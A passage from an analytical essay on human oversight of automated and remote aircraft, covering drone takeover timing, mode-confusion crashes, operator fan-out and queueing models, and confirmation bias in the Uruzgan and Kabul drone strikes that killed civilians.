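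These five cases do not show how often mismatches cause crashes, because they stand out for ending badly and nobody has published a count of the transfers in which a crew corrected a mismatch or a mismatch did no harm. In four of the five, following an existing procedure would have prevented the mismatch or made it harmless, which suggests that procedures alone are a weak defence when crews are hurried or confused. After Nogales, the National Transportation Safety Board noted a proposal to block transfers between consoles when their levers are in different positions.

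### How long did the crew have?

The Africa crash gives unusually good figures for the time a crew needs to take over. The aircraft hit the ground 23 seconds after the pilot switched off the automation. A re-creation in a simulator showed that the pilot could probably have avoided the crash by advancing the throttle within 18 seconds. The remaining five seconds are a rough estimate of how long the engine and aircraft needed to respond. For a successful takeover,

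link delay + noticing + diagnosis + action + engine response ≤ time until impact

With five of the 23 seconds set aside for the engine, everything else had to fit into 18.

The sensor operator spoke up about ten seconds after the switch. That left the crew eight seconds to realise that the throttle was at idle and move it, but they took about 12. If they had recognised the problem from the first warnings, they would have had most of the 18 seconds to respond.

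This crew was at the airfield and had a line-of-sight link, so link delay was probably a small part of the total. A satellite crew would have had less time. If the picture arrived 1.2 seconds late and the command took another 1.2 seconds to reach the aircraft, the eight seconds would shrink to less than six. Satellite delay matters more now that distant crews can take off and land by satellite.

The board thought it "reasonable to expect" a pilot to analyse the situation and respond in under 18 seconds. That may be right for most pilots, but the simulator test showed how late the aircraft could still recover, not how quickly an unsuspecting crew would find the cause. A deadline that the average crew meets comfortably can still be unsafe, because some crews will be slower. To illustrate with invented response times, suppose crews take 12 seconds on average to notice, diagnose and act, with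 a normal distribution and a standard deviation of four seconds. About 7% would miss an 18-second deadline. If a satellite link took up 2.4 of those 18 seconds, about 18% would miss it.

The Kanoya crew had far less time once the link returned. The aircraft stalled after four seconds, and the pilot took 11 to push the throttle forward. Few crews could notice, diagnose and correct a surprise in four seconds, so the Kanoya crew's realistic chance to act was in the 15 seconds before the link came back.

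### The same problems with pilots on board

Even a pilot on board can misunderstand what the automation is doing. *Mode confusion* happens when a system is in a different mode from the one its operator thinks it is in, and so behaves unexpectedly. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied it in airline cockpits in the 1990s, argued that it becomes more likely as automation gains more modes and switches between them on its own, because pilots then have to keep track of changes they did not make.

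In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, France, killing 87 people, after what was probably a confusion much like the one over the lever at Nogales. The pilots used the same knob to select either an angle of descent or a rate of descent. Investigators thought the crew had probably entered "33" for an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in rate-of-descent mode, which set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as steep as intended.

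The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013, which killed three people, was more like the Africa accident. The pilot moved the thrust levers to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode that did not control speed. The crew expected the throttle to add power when the aircraft slowed, and noticed too late that it had not.

Carrigan and colleagues describe the Nogales accident as mode confusion, because the pilot did not realise that the two levers disagreed. A simpler explanation is that the pilot skipped a step while hurrying. The difference matters for prevention, because training on the lever's functions would help a pilot who did not know what it would do, but would do much less for one who knew and forgot to check. Both explanations could be true, since the pilot had limited experience with the lever, which makes mode confusion plausible, and admitted to being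 in a hurry, which supports a skipped step.

Air France Flight 447 shows that a sudden transfer of control to the pilots can fail even when they have several minutes to recover and there is no mismatched lever. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic throttle. The aircraft was almost level, and the pilots could have kept it that way by holding a suitable pitch and power setting. Instead, one of them raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled.

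Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded that the crew did not realize they were stalling.

The pilots of Flight 447 could feel the aircraft shaking and heard a stall warning continuously for 54 seconds. But the warning also misled them, because it stopped when the measured airspeed became too low for the computers to treat as valid, and sometimes restarted when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. Extra sensory information and time therefore help only if the crew can interpret what they perceive. Unlike remote pilots with a failing link, the crew did not have to wonder whether the aircraft was still receiving commands.

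The BEA also found that the two co-pilots had no high-altitude training in flying the aircraft by hand or handling unreliable airspeed. This adds to Bainbridge's concern that manual skill fades without use. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues found in 2010 that airline pilots who had recently done more flying by hand controlled a simulated aircraft better in some respects. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their instrument scanning and hand-flying were rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

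Casner's result fits these drone accidents better than a loss of hand-flying skill does. The Kanoya pilot had flown 19 sorties in the previous 30 days and had just landed normally by hand. Pitching up too steeply was a handling error, but it came after the crew had missed the chance to match the throttle. In the African accident, the correct action was to push one lever forward, which takes almost no manual skill. The hard part was recognising in time that the lever was the problem. Regular manual landings would give crews little practice at that, because the throttle already controls the engine throughout a manual landing.

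## How many aircraft can one person supervise?

The number depends on the aircraft. In simulations, military drone pilots have each kept up to five large drones clear of other traffic, and pilots inspecting buildings have each managed ten small ones with little loss of output. But a person can work on only one difficult problem at a time, so they can rescue far fewer aircraft when several fail at once than they can supervise in normal operation.

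### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of aircraft one operator can supervise at an acceptable standard. The usual formula comes from research on ground robots by Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and uses two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and *interaction time* is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to that level.

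Each aircraft alternates between the two, and takes up the operator's attention only during the interaction. Its share of that attention is

interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

The maximum number of aircraft is one divided by this share:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, it takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. The operator spends a minute on each of the ten drones in turn, and gets back to the first just as its nine minutes run out.

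With ten drones, this operator never has a free moment, so ten is an upper limit and not a sensible staffing level. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. This operator would be busy 70% of the time with seven drones. Boredom from too little work can also harm performance.

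Neglect time and interaction time both vary. Neglect time gets shorter when there are more obstacles, or when operators distrust the automation and step in sooner than they need to. Interaction time tends to grow with the fleet, because the operator has to remember what each aircraft was doing. A fan-out of ten calculated from tests with a single drone will therefore be too high.

### How waiting reduces fan-out

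The basic formula assumes that the operator attends to each aircraft the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell describe three reasons why an aircraft may have to wait. The operator may be working out what to do about it, may be busy with another aircraft, or may not have noticed the problem. They count the first wait as part of interaction time and add the other two:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + time in the queue + time unnoticed) + 1

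In the example, if each drone also waits 30 seconds in a queue and goes unnoticed for 90 seconds, fan-out drops from ten to four (9/3 + 1).

This correction is rough. The formula treats a problem that nobody has noticed as if it took up the operator's attention. The waits also depend on the number of aircraft, which the formula is supposed to predict. Cummings and Mitchell present the result only as an upper limit.

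In one experiment, 12 people, most of whom had military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated strike drones in two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. On average, drones waited 82 seconds while the operator dealt with them, 35 seconds in the queue for the operator's attention, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these figures do not apply directly to real missions. Including the waits cut the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped the operator.

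One version of the software highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes to avoid them. People who used it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people tried each version, so the experiment is weak evidence about which kind of help is best. The finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting is more convincing, because it held in both the easier and harder sessions.

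Queues can form even if the operator notices every request immediately. Suppose the nine minutes and the one minute in the earlier example are averages, and the actual times vary at random.[^] Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, each of the ten drones would wait about two minutes for attention on average, even though the operator would be idle 17% of the time. This happens because some requests arrive close together, and the operator cannot use quiet periods to deal with problems that have not happened yet.

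### What happens when every aircraft needs help at once?

So far, each drone has needed help independently of the others, but a thunderstorm can affect all ten at once. If each rescue takes a minute, the first drone gets help immediately and the tenth waits nine minutes. If the drones can stay in the air for only five minutes, the operator loses the other five after saving the first five. The neglect time of nine minutes does not apply here, because it is how long a drone can be left alone in normal flight.

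If the radio network fails instead, no command can reach any of the drones until it recovers. All ten follow their lost-link logic, and the operator can only take steps such as warning air traffic controllers and keeping landing sites clear. When the link returns, the operator has to check the aircraft one by one, so the last has been reconnected for nine minutes before anyone looks at it. The Kanoya crash, in which the Reaper stalled four seconds after its link came back, shows how dangerous that delay could be near the ground.

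An operator's average workload does not show how long drones wait for help. An operator who handles ten one-minute problems in an eight-hour shift is busy for about 2% of it, however the problems are spaced. No drone waits if the problems come 48 minutes apart, but if a storm causes all ten at once, the last drone waits nine minutes.

Failure rates for individual aircraft don't show how often several will need rescuing at once. Suppose ten drones fly at a time and each needs rescuing on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more drones will need rescuing together about once in 22,000 group flights. If every failure comes from a fault that affects the whole group, all ten will need rescuing together once in 1,000 group flights.

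Even routine work comes in bunches. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, modelled a remote pilot making radio calls to air traffic control for air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. They took the length of the calls from an earlier NASA simulation with 12 licensed pilots, then ran 1,000 simulated half-hours for each fleet size:

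| Air taxis | Share of time pilot is busy | Average wait before a call | Average longest queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 s | 1.4 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 s | 2.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 s | 5.3 calls |

In one run with 12 aircraft, the pilot was on the radio for 11 and a half minutes without a break. Saephan and Sadler compared runs with the same number of aircraft and found that those with the lowest average workload often had longer queues than typical runs, because the calls came in clusters separated by quiet periods.

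The model covered only routine calls, with no emergencies and no time for the pilot to switch attention between aircraft. Under those conditions, six to ten air taxis kept a pilot busy roughly 40% to 70% of the time, which is manageable judging by average workload alone. In the earlier simulation with real pilots, those with 12 aircraft rated their workload near the top of the scale, and mistakes such as using the wrong callsign were common even with four.

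### Experiments with different numbers of aircraft

*A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, describes a NASA test of 15 military drone pilots with one, three and five simulated Reapers. The pilots flew to a series of locations, circled each for a set time, and steered away from other traffic when an alert sounded. Each 40-minute session included six planned conflicts.

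| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that ended in a loss of safe separation | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Circling tasks completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Extra time spent circling after a task was finished | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Time taken to send an aircraft back on course | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |

Pilots with more aircraft avoided traffic almost as well but wasted much more time. This is probably because a sound and a coloured warning alerted them to each conflict, whereas they had to remember that an aircraft had finished circling or could return to its route. Only one of the three losses of separation came from a slow response. In the other two, the pilot turned back towards the original course too early. Three losses are too few to show whether supervising five aircraft is more dangerous than supervising one.

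Pilots had more trouble when two aircraft had conflicts at once. They took about 17 seconds to respond for the aircraft they were already looking at and 30 seconds for the other, and sometimes did not notice the second conflict until its alert became more urgent. The experiment never had more than two conflicts at once, but if each further conflict added another 13 seconds, the response to a fourth would take nearly a minute. The system's yellow guidance covered conflicts up to 55 seconds away, so the fourth response might come too late even if the pilot made no mistakes. The pilots said three aircraft was about the most they could comfortably manage.

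More recently, *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared the fan-out formula with what pilots could do. The team built a mixed reality display that shows a drone fleet above a miniature 3D city. In their building inspection simulation, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for an average of about 25 seconds, which gives a fan-out of between ten and 11. Six experienced pilots then supervised five, ten and 15 drones for seven minutes each. They had to restart drones after charging, reroute them, and take over by hand when one lost its GPS signal.

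The prediction was about right for output. Each drone inspected 39.6 points on average in the fleet of five, 38.2 in the fleet of ten and 32.1 in the fleet of 15. But the pilots were already less aware of the drones' status with ten than with five. When the researchers paused the simulation and asked how many drones had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop within the next minute, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.86 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with 15. A company that looked only at output could easily conclude that ten drones were as manageable as five. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only six pilots, but their comments fit the same pattern. One called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would supervise 15 only in a simulator.

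Operators at NASA's Langley Research Center worried that they would pay much less attention to each part of the control station if they had to monitor ten vehicles. The researchers concluded that going from four to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display, according to Aerospace America. They based this partly on static mock-ups of the screens, so it is a design judgement rather than a measured limit. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said that the number of aircraft one person can supervise depends on what the operator has to do, although an audience member at their presentation understood them to say that more than four would be a problem.

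### Sharing aircraft among several operators

A company can let a small team of pilots share one large fleet instead of giving each pilot a separate one. NASA calls this *m:N operations*, where *m* is the number of pilots and *N* the number of aircraft. A drone that needs attention can then go to whichever pilot is free. With the same random timing as before, drones wait two minutes on average when four pilots each supervise ten of their own, but just under one minute when the four share all 40.

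Sharing also helps if a storm hits only part of the fleet. With ten of the 40 drones in trouble, the four pilots can divide them up, and the last drone waits two minutes instead of nine. But if the storm hits all 40, each pilot again has ten to rescue and the last drones wait nine minutes. Only spare pilots, or drones that can handle the storm without a pilot, would shorten that wait.

The calculation also assumes that changing pilots takes no time. But the new pilot has to find out what the aircraft is doing, and transfers of control have destroyed several Reapers and Predators. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* lists mechanical failures and busier airspace among the reasons for handing over an aircraft, and notes that these conditions can increase workload. Handovers may therefore be most common when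 the team has the least time for them.

According to Saephan and Sadler, a NASA working group on these operations has suggested that workload depends more on the number of problems that need a person than on the number of aircraft. A hundred drones that never need help are less work than two that constantly do. The group is developing simulations to measure when people have to intervene. Fleet operators could use them to assess safety before applying for FAA certification.

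### Commanding several aircraft is not the same as rescuing them

A demonstration that one person can command a fleet is little evidence of whether that person could rescue an aircraft in trouble. Commanding a fleet mostly means giving it goals while everything works. To rescue an aircraft, the operator has to notice the problem, understand it and correct it in time, perhaps while other aircraft are also in trouble.

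In 2026 Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing an air taxi with no cockpit, announced that one supervisor could safely manage three autonomous aircraft. The announcement followed four days of simulations with NASA, in which supervisors dealt with real air traffic controllers and sometimes with more than one emergency at a time. Brinkmann writes in Aerospace America that Wisk declined to say how many flights it had simulated. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* reports that the researchers measured response times, delays, situation awareness and workload, but gives no results. Wisk and NASA were right to include simultaneous emergencies, but outsiders cannot check the claim that three aircraft are safe without knowing how many such emergencies there were and how quickly supervisors resolved them.

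*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft and is designed to leave a person the authority to override it. At one minute per aircraft, overriding all 200 individually would take three hours and 20 minutes. A single command such as "everyone land" would be much faster but works only if the same response is safe for every aircraft.

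Researchers could measure how many aircraft one person can rescue by making one, two, three and then more fail together unexpectedly, and counting how many the person saves each time. Some of the failures should set off no alarm, since Monk and colleagues found that pilots were much slower at tasks that had no alarm. Average workload and the number of missions completed would not measure this.

### Delivery drones

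By November 2024, five US operators had FAA certification to deliver packages in limited areas with small teams of pilots managing many drones beyond their view, according to Saephan and Sadler. These companies need special permission because the ordinary US rules for small drones do not let one pilot fly several at once. Certification does not show how many drones a pilot could save in an emergency.

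The industry's ambitions go much further than the ratios in the experiments. NASA slides from 2019 list a small drone delivery project that aimed for one operator per four drones at first and four operators per 400 in the long term. The initial goal is close to what pilots have managed in simulators, but the long-term goal would give each operator 100 drones. If an intervention takes one minute, then by the fan-out formula each drone would have to fly for 99 minutes between interventions, even if the operator were always busy. For 20-minute deliveries, that is at most about one intervention every five flights.

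A storm that affected all 400 drones would leave the last ones waiting 99 minutes, longer than typical delivery drones can stay in the air. At this ratio, people cannot be the backup for a failure across the fleet. The software has to land the drones safely by itself, and the operators mainly help by stopping launches before the weather arrives, moving landing sites and handling the few cases the software cannot.

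Ratios for delivery drones may not apply to larger aircraft. Experimental m:N flights in the United States take place mainly around Dallas, in special airspace where pilots don't routinely have to talk to air traffic control, according to UST Media. In a simulation, radio calls alone kept the pilot of 12 air taxis busy 80% of the time.

### Fighter pilots and collaborative combat aircraft

A fighter pilot who directs uncrewed jets must also fly and fight in their own aircraft. Proposals have ranged from three to eight collaborative combat aircraft per crewed fighter, and it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*).

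The flight evidence falls well short of either figure. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in simulated combat tasks, according to D'Urso. Crewed fighters had flown alongside the new drones that summer but did not control them. The October flight did not test how many drones a pilot can direct, or what the pilot could do if one malfunctioned in a fight.

The fan-out formula gives the time each drone would have to operate alone between instructions. If each instruction takes 15 seconds and the pilot has nothing else to do, a pilot directing eight drones must leave each one alone for one minute and 45 seconds. If flying the fighter takes half of the pilot's attention, that rises to three minutes and 45 seconds. These timings are invented, but any realistic figures would show the same effect, because the basic formula leaves out the attention the pilot needs to fly the fighter.

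Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, said in December 2026 that operators in general already face an overwhelming cognitive load, and warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the Air Force connects all its systems. He wants software to reduce a complex battle to a few fairly simple decisions, and wants crews to make their mistakes in simulators before they try the same thing in flight.

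Simpler decisions would shorten each interaction and so raise fan-out. But they would also give the pilot less information for spotting a drone that has misunderstood the situation, so a problem could go unnoticed for longer. In combat, the aircraft are especially likely to need help at the same time. A missile attack could threaten the fighter and several of its drones within seconds, and the pilot would have to protect the fighter first.

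## Why have drone strikes hit the wrong people when humans made the decision?

In the two best-documented cases, US personnel decided early on that they were watching enemy fighters, then interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit that belief. In one, the officer who approved the strike never heard the analysts' most important doubt. Both strikes had a human "in the loop", because people interpreted the video, judged the threat and gave the order, and no software chose either target.

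### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a 12-member US Special Forces team and about 50 Afghan police and soldiers landed at Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, to look for a bomb factory. They picked up radio messages calling Taliban fighters to gather for an attack. At 4:54 a.m. the crew of a gunship reported vehicles five or six kilometres away. The team's air controller, who relayed messages between the ground commander and the aircraft, replied that the vehicles were "bad" and that the team would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". According to *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), only the vehicles' presence in the area connected them to the radio messages.

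The passengers were civilians, mostly Hazaras, a minority with a long history of persecution by the Taliban. They were travelling together for safety.

A Predator crew in Nevada took over the surveillance. What they saw reached the ground commander in four steps:

1. The crew and a team of video analysts in Florida watched the same video.
2. The lead analyst condensed her team's observations into chat messages to the crew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011).
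3. The pilot summarised the situation by radio for the air controller.
4. The air controller told the commander. Neither of them could see the video or the chat.

The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed the night from the Army's 2,000-page investigation file. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, part of that reconstruction, shows how observations changed on the way:

| Time | Observation | What the pilot radioed |
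|---|---|---|
| 5:36–5:38 | Analysts report one child, then two | "Two possible children" |
| 5:40 | Passengers get back into the vehicles; the crew think they see a struggle | "Potential use of human shields" |
| 7:10 | Analysts say the vehicles seem to be leaving and are too far away to be flanking the troops | Nothing about the analysts' view |
| 7:38 | Analysts report two possible children; the camera operator guesses they are about 12 | "Early teens" |

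The air controller replied to the last message that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous".

The crew also explained away evidence that did not fit. When they could not see weapons, the pilot said the men were hiding them under their clothes. When the passengers stopped to pray, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. At about 6:50 two fighter jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The crew thought the turn might be the start of a flanking attack. The pilot later told investigators that this was the "conservative" interpretation because it protected the troops, but a mistake would kill the people in the vehicles.

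Shortly after 8:00, a military lawyer at the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar watched the video and advised that there were no grounds for a strike. Officers there decided to have helicopters stop the vehicles and search them. The ground commander did not know about their decision. He feared the Taliban were about to surround his troops, and he cleared two other helicopters to fire. He says he told headquarters first, but an officer there says they would have stopped the attack if he had. Investigators could not settle the matter because their transcripts of his pre-strike reports stopped at 6:50.

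The helicopters destroyed the vehicles at about 8:46. By then the convoy was at least 15 kilometres from Khod, nearly three times as far as when the gunship crew first saw it. The US counted 15 or 16 dead and village elders counted 23, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. Within six minutes, someone reported seeing women in the wreckage. A survivor said women had got out of the vehicles at the prayer stop more than two hours earlier, when the Predator was watching.

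### What the Army found

Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's investigation. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), he found that the Predator crew had reported inaccurately and had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also found that command posts had failed to analyse the situation properly and that the ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. Holder reports that McHale thought the strike might not have happened if the crew had passed on the analysts' assessments. McHale found no breach of the laws of war. The US commander in Afghanistan reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

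Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* reports that an investigator identified 19 passages in which the crew seemed predisposed to confirm the target, and 13 in which they modified the analysts' assessments. The crew's squadron commander disputed this emphasis on the crew, replying that the air controller had favoured a strike before they arrived and that their private talk had not affected the pilot's radio messages. The commander was right about the controller, as the 4:54 message shows, but the claim about the radio messages is hard to accept because the pilot never passed on the analysts' view that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking.

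### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike on a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul killed three men and seven children, all civilians. Three days earlier a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 US troops, and a strike cell in Qatar was trying to prevent another attack. The cell spent eight hours following Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, as he drove around the city.

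Ahmadi's movements looked suspicious to people expecting a bomb. US officials said he had visited a possible Islamic State safe house and loaded what might have been explosives. The New York Times later reported that he had been giving colleagues lifts and carrying containers of water. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that the operators believed the car held Islamic State fighters and explosives, and that they fired after he pulled into the courtyard of his home.

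The Air Force Inspector General, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the Kabul drone strike that killed 10 civilians. He interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*). He blamed "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video contained evidence of a child at the site two minutes before launch, but the strike team did not notice it (Kaufman and Liebermann, *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*). Said found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence. He described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021).

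The full report on the Kabul strike is classified, and The Intercept (2021) describes a one-page public summary. Outsiders therefore cannot trace how each observation passed through the strike team, as they can for Uruzgan.

### Which failures did the investigators establish?

| Failure | Uruzgan | Kabul |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow or poor video | Crew and analysts described it to investigators; Gregory emphasises it | Not established publicly |
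| Ambiguous evidence | Gregory's interpretation: rifles and lookouts also fitted wary travellers | Inspector General found that people had misinterpreted the intelligence |
| Confirmation bias | Army found that a desire to use force skewed the crew's reports; "confirmation bias" is a later label | Inspector General's finding |
| Information lost between teams | Army's finding | Inspector General's finding |
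| Time pressure | Army praised the ground commander's patience; one senior officer wrongly believed the vehicles were getting closer | Inspector General noted that the team had only hours |
| Approval based on someone else's summary | Army found that the ground commander misunderstood the situation | Not established publicly |

The video at Uruzgan seriously limited what the crew could see. A safety observer compared it to looking "through a soda-straw", according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). The camera mostly followed the first vehicle, whose visible passengers were all men, while the women and children were in the other two. But poor video does not explain why the crew were so certain, because seeing so little should have made them less sure.

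The Inspector General said that he had weeks to review data that the Kabul team had to judge in hours (Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*). The team's eight hours were still far longer than the seconds available to the Reaper crews who lost control of their aircraft near the ground. The belief that waiting could let a bomber reach the airport probably put more pressure on the team than the shortage of time did.

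### How confirmation bias works in surveillance

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to interpret unclear evidence as supporting it. An invented example shows where the Predator crew's reasoning went wrong. Suppose an observer thinks a convoy is equally likely to be carrying fighters or civilians. During a long search, the observer would see a rifle in 90% of convoys carrying fighters and in 60% of those carrying civilians, because rifles are common in the area.

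| Result of the search | Probability that they are fighters |
|---|---|
| Before the search | 50% |
| Rifle seen | 60% |
| No rifle seen | 20% |

The Predator crew treated possible rifles as evidence of fighters. They treated missing rifles as evidence that the fighters were hiding them, so no result of the search could have changed their minds. If seeing a rifle makes fighters more likely, searching and not finding one must make them less likely. In this case, a rifle was weak evidence of fighters, and a long search without finding one was fairly strong evidence against them.

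The crew and the ground team also reinforced each other. The air controller described the vehicles as "tactical maneuvering" at 5:03, before the Predator crew had looked at them. Six minutes later the Predator pilot reported "definite tactical movement". The ground commander could easily have taken this as independent confirmation, but others had already decided what the movement meant before the crew joined the conversation.

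Holder offers a different explanation, the "achievement of compliance". On this view, the crew and ground team were trying to meet the requirements for a lawful strike, such as finding weapons and adult men, and did not ask whether the passengers might be civilians. The air controller's remark about getting "enough to engage" supports this. The two explanations could both be true, but they suggest different remedies. Training about bias might help people who misread the evidence, but if the rules lead people to focus on whether a strike is permitted, somebody also has to ask who else the passengers could be. Holder notes that Uruzgan is a single case with no comparable public records, so it cannot show how common this behaviour is.

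### Does distance create a "moral buffer"?

Some critics think remote crews kill too readily because they are so far from the people they watch. Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions. In this account, automation can make operators feel that the machine is in charge, and screens and physical distance can weaken their emotional response to the harm they cause.

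For the second part, Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. About 35% refused to continue when the victim was in another room, compared with 60% when the victim was in the same room and 70% when participants had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate. Distance made a large difference, but a drone crew's situation doesn't closely match any of these conditions. The crew can watch someone for hours, but without sound and from too far away to make out a face.

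Close watching may also create sympathy for only one side. The Predator pilot at Uruzgan told investigators, "I do experience stuff along with the guys on the ground", meaning the US troops. That sympathy may have made the crew more willing to attack anyone who seemed to threaten the troops.

Research shows that operating drones remotely can distress crews. In a 2014 survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3% reported symptoms severe enough to meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of about 700 drone pilots and 5,000 pilots of crewed aircraft. They found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups after adjusting for factors such as age and deployments. Both studies may understate the harm, because pilots who admit to symptoms risk losing permission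 to fly.

These results count against the idea that drone crews feel nothing, but they do not refute Cummings's idea of a moral buffer. A buffer would affect people while they are deciding, but distress may come afterwards, when they see the bodies. The Uruzgan crew called the convoy a "sweet target" before the strike and only later recognised women and children. Low rates of distress would not prove that a buffer exists either, because drone crews also face much less danger than troops in combat.

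Uruzgan is poor evidence that distance was the main problem. Before the Predator crew had formed an opinion, the air controller, who was on the ground and expected an attack, already wanted to destroy the vehicles. The analysts in Florida were as remote as the crew and watched the same video, but were more cautious. Fear for the troops and how the crew saw their job explain these differences better than distance does.

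A study by Larry Lewis, cited in Geographical Imaginations, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan in 2010–11 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by conventional aircraft. The crews' distance from the battlefield could explain this, but so could differences in missions or training. The Los Angeles Times reported that in 2011 new drone pilots received 44 hours of cockpit training before joining a squadron, while pilots of traditional warplanes received at least 200.

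### Would a second reviewer or AI help?

A second reviewer helps most when their mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a visible child 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the child 4% of the time. But if the same blurred image or expectation misleads them both, they could both miss the child as often as 20% of the time.

Adding reviewers may therefore do little to prevent these mistakes. During the Uruzgan surveillance, the Florida unit doubled the staff in every analyst position, but they all watched the same narrow video. Cummings also warns that people tend to feel less responsible for a task when they share it.

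A reviewer can watch the same video and disagree, as the lawyer in Kandahar did. The lawyer had not spent the night searching for weapons, and asked whether the passengers had shown any hostile intent. Neither the lawyer's advice nor the analysts' doubt about flanking reached the ground commander. In April 2011, a Predator strike in Afghanistan killed two US servicemen after a similar failure. An analyst had doubts, but the pilot did not know about them and the analyst could not hear the radio messages showing that a strike was imminent, according to the Portland Press Herald. A second reviewer therefore needs a direct line to the person approving the strike, and preferably the power to delay it.

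AI image analysis could help because software can check every frame for people the size of a child, and it does not get tired or fear for the troops. But it would probably repeat human errors if its training data came from analysts who had labelled civilians as fighters, or if operators told it to look only for weapons. It also cannot recover details that the camera did not record.

A report of "no children detected" could be especially misleading. Suppose there is a 30% chance that children are present, and the software detects them 60% of the time when they are there and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when they are not. If it detects none, the chance that children are present is still 16%. Operators biased towards machine advice might treat that chance as zero.

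The software would be more useful as an independent check if reviewers recorded their own judgement before seeing its result. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) recommends a similar approach, called cognitive forcing, in which an interface makes users think actively before they decide. Researchers could test whether this works by giving crews recordings of fighters and civilians, along with the same misleading intelligence. They could then compare crews that have a second human reviewer, AI analysis or no second check. For each group, they should count how often a strike on civilians is correctly stopped and how often a strike on fighters is wrongly stopped, and record whether any warning reaches the person approving the strike in time.

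## How much safety does a human backup add?

A human backup makes an aircraft safer if the person prevents more accidents than they cause. Airline pilots almost certainly do, but remote pilots may not always, because some drone failures destroy the aircraft before anyone can respond, and others give the pilot the same false information as the software.

### Calculating the risk

The accident rate has two parts:

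accident rate = failure rate × (1 − recovery rate) + intervention accident rate

The failure rate counts automation failures that would destroy the aircraft if nobody stepped in. The recovery rate is the share of those failures in which the person saves the aircraft. An intervention accident is one where the aircraft would have landed safely if the person had not intervened. The Reaper crash in Africa in February 2024 is probably an example, because the software was flying a normal takeoff until the pilot switched it off with the throttle at zero.

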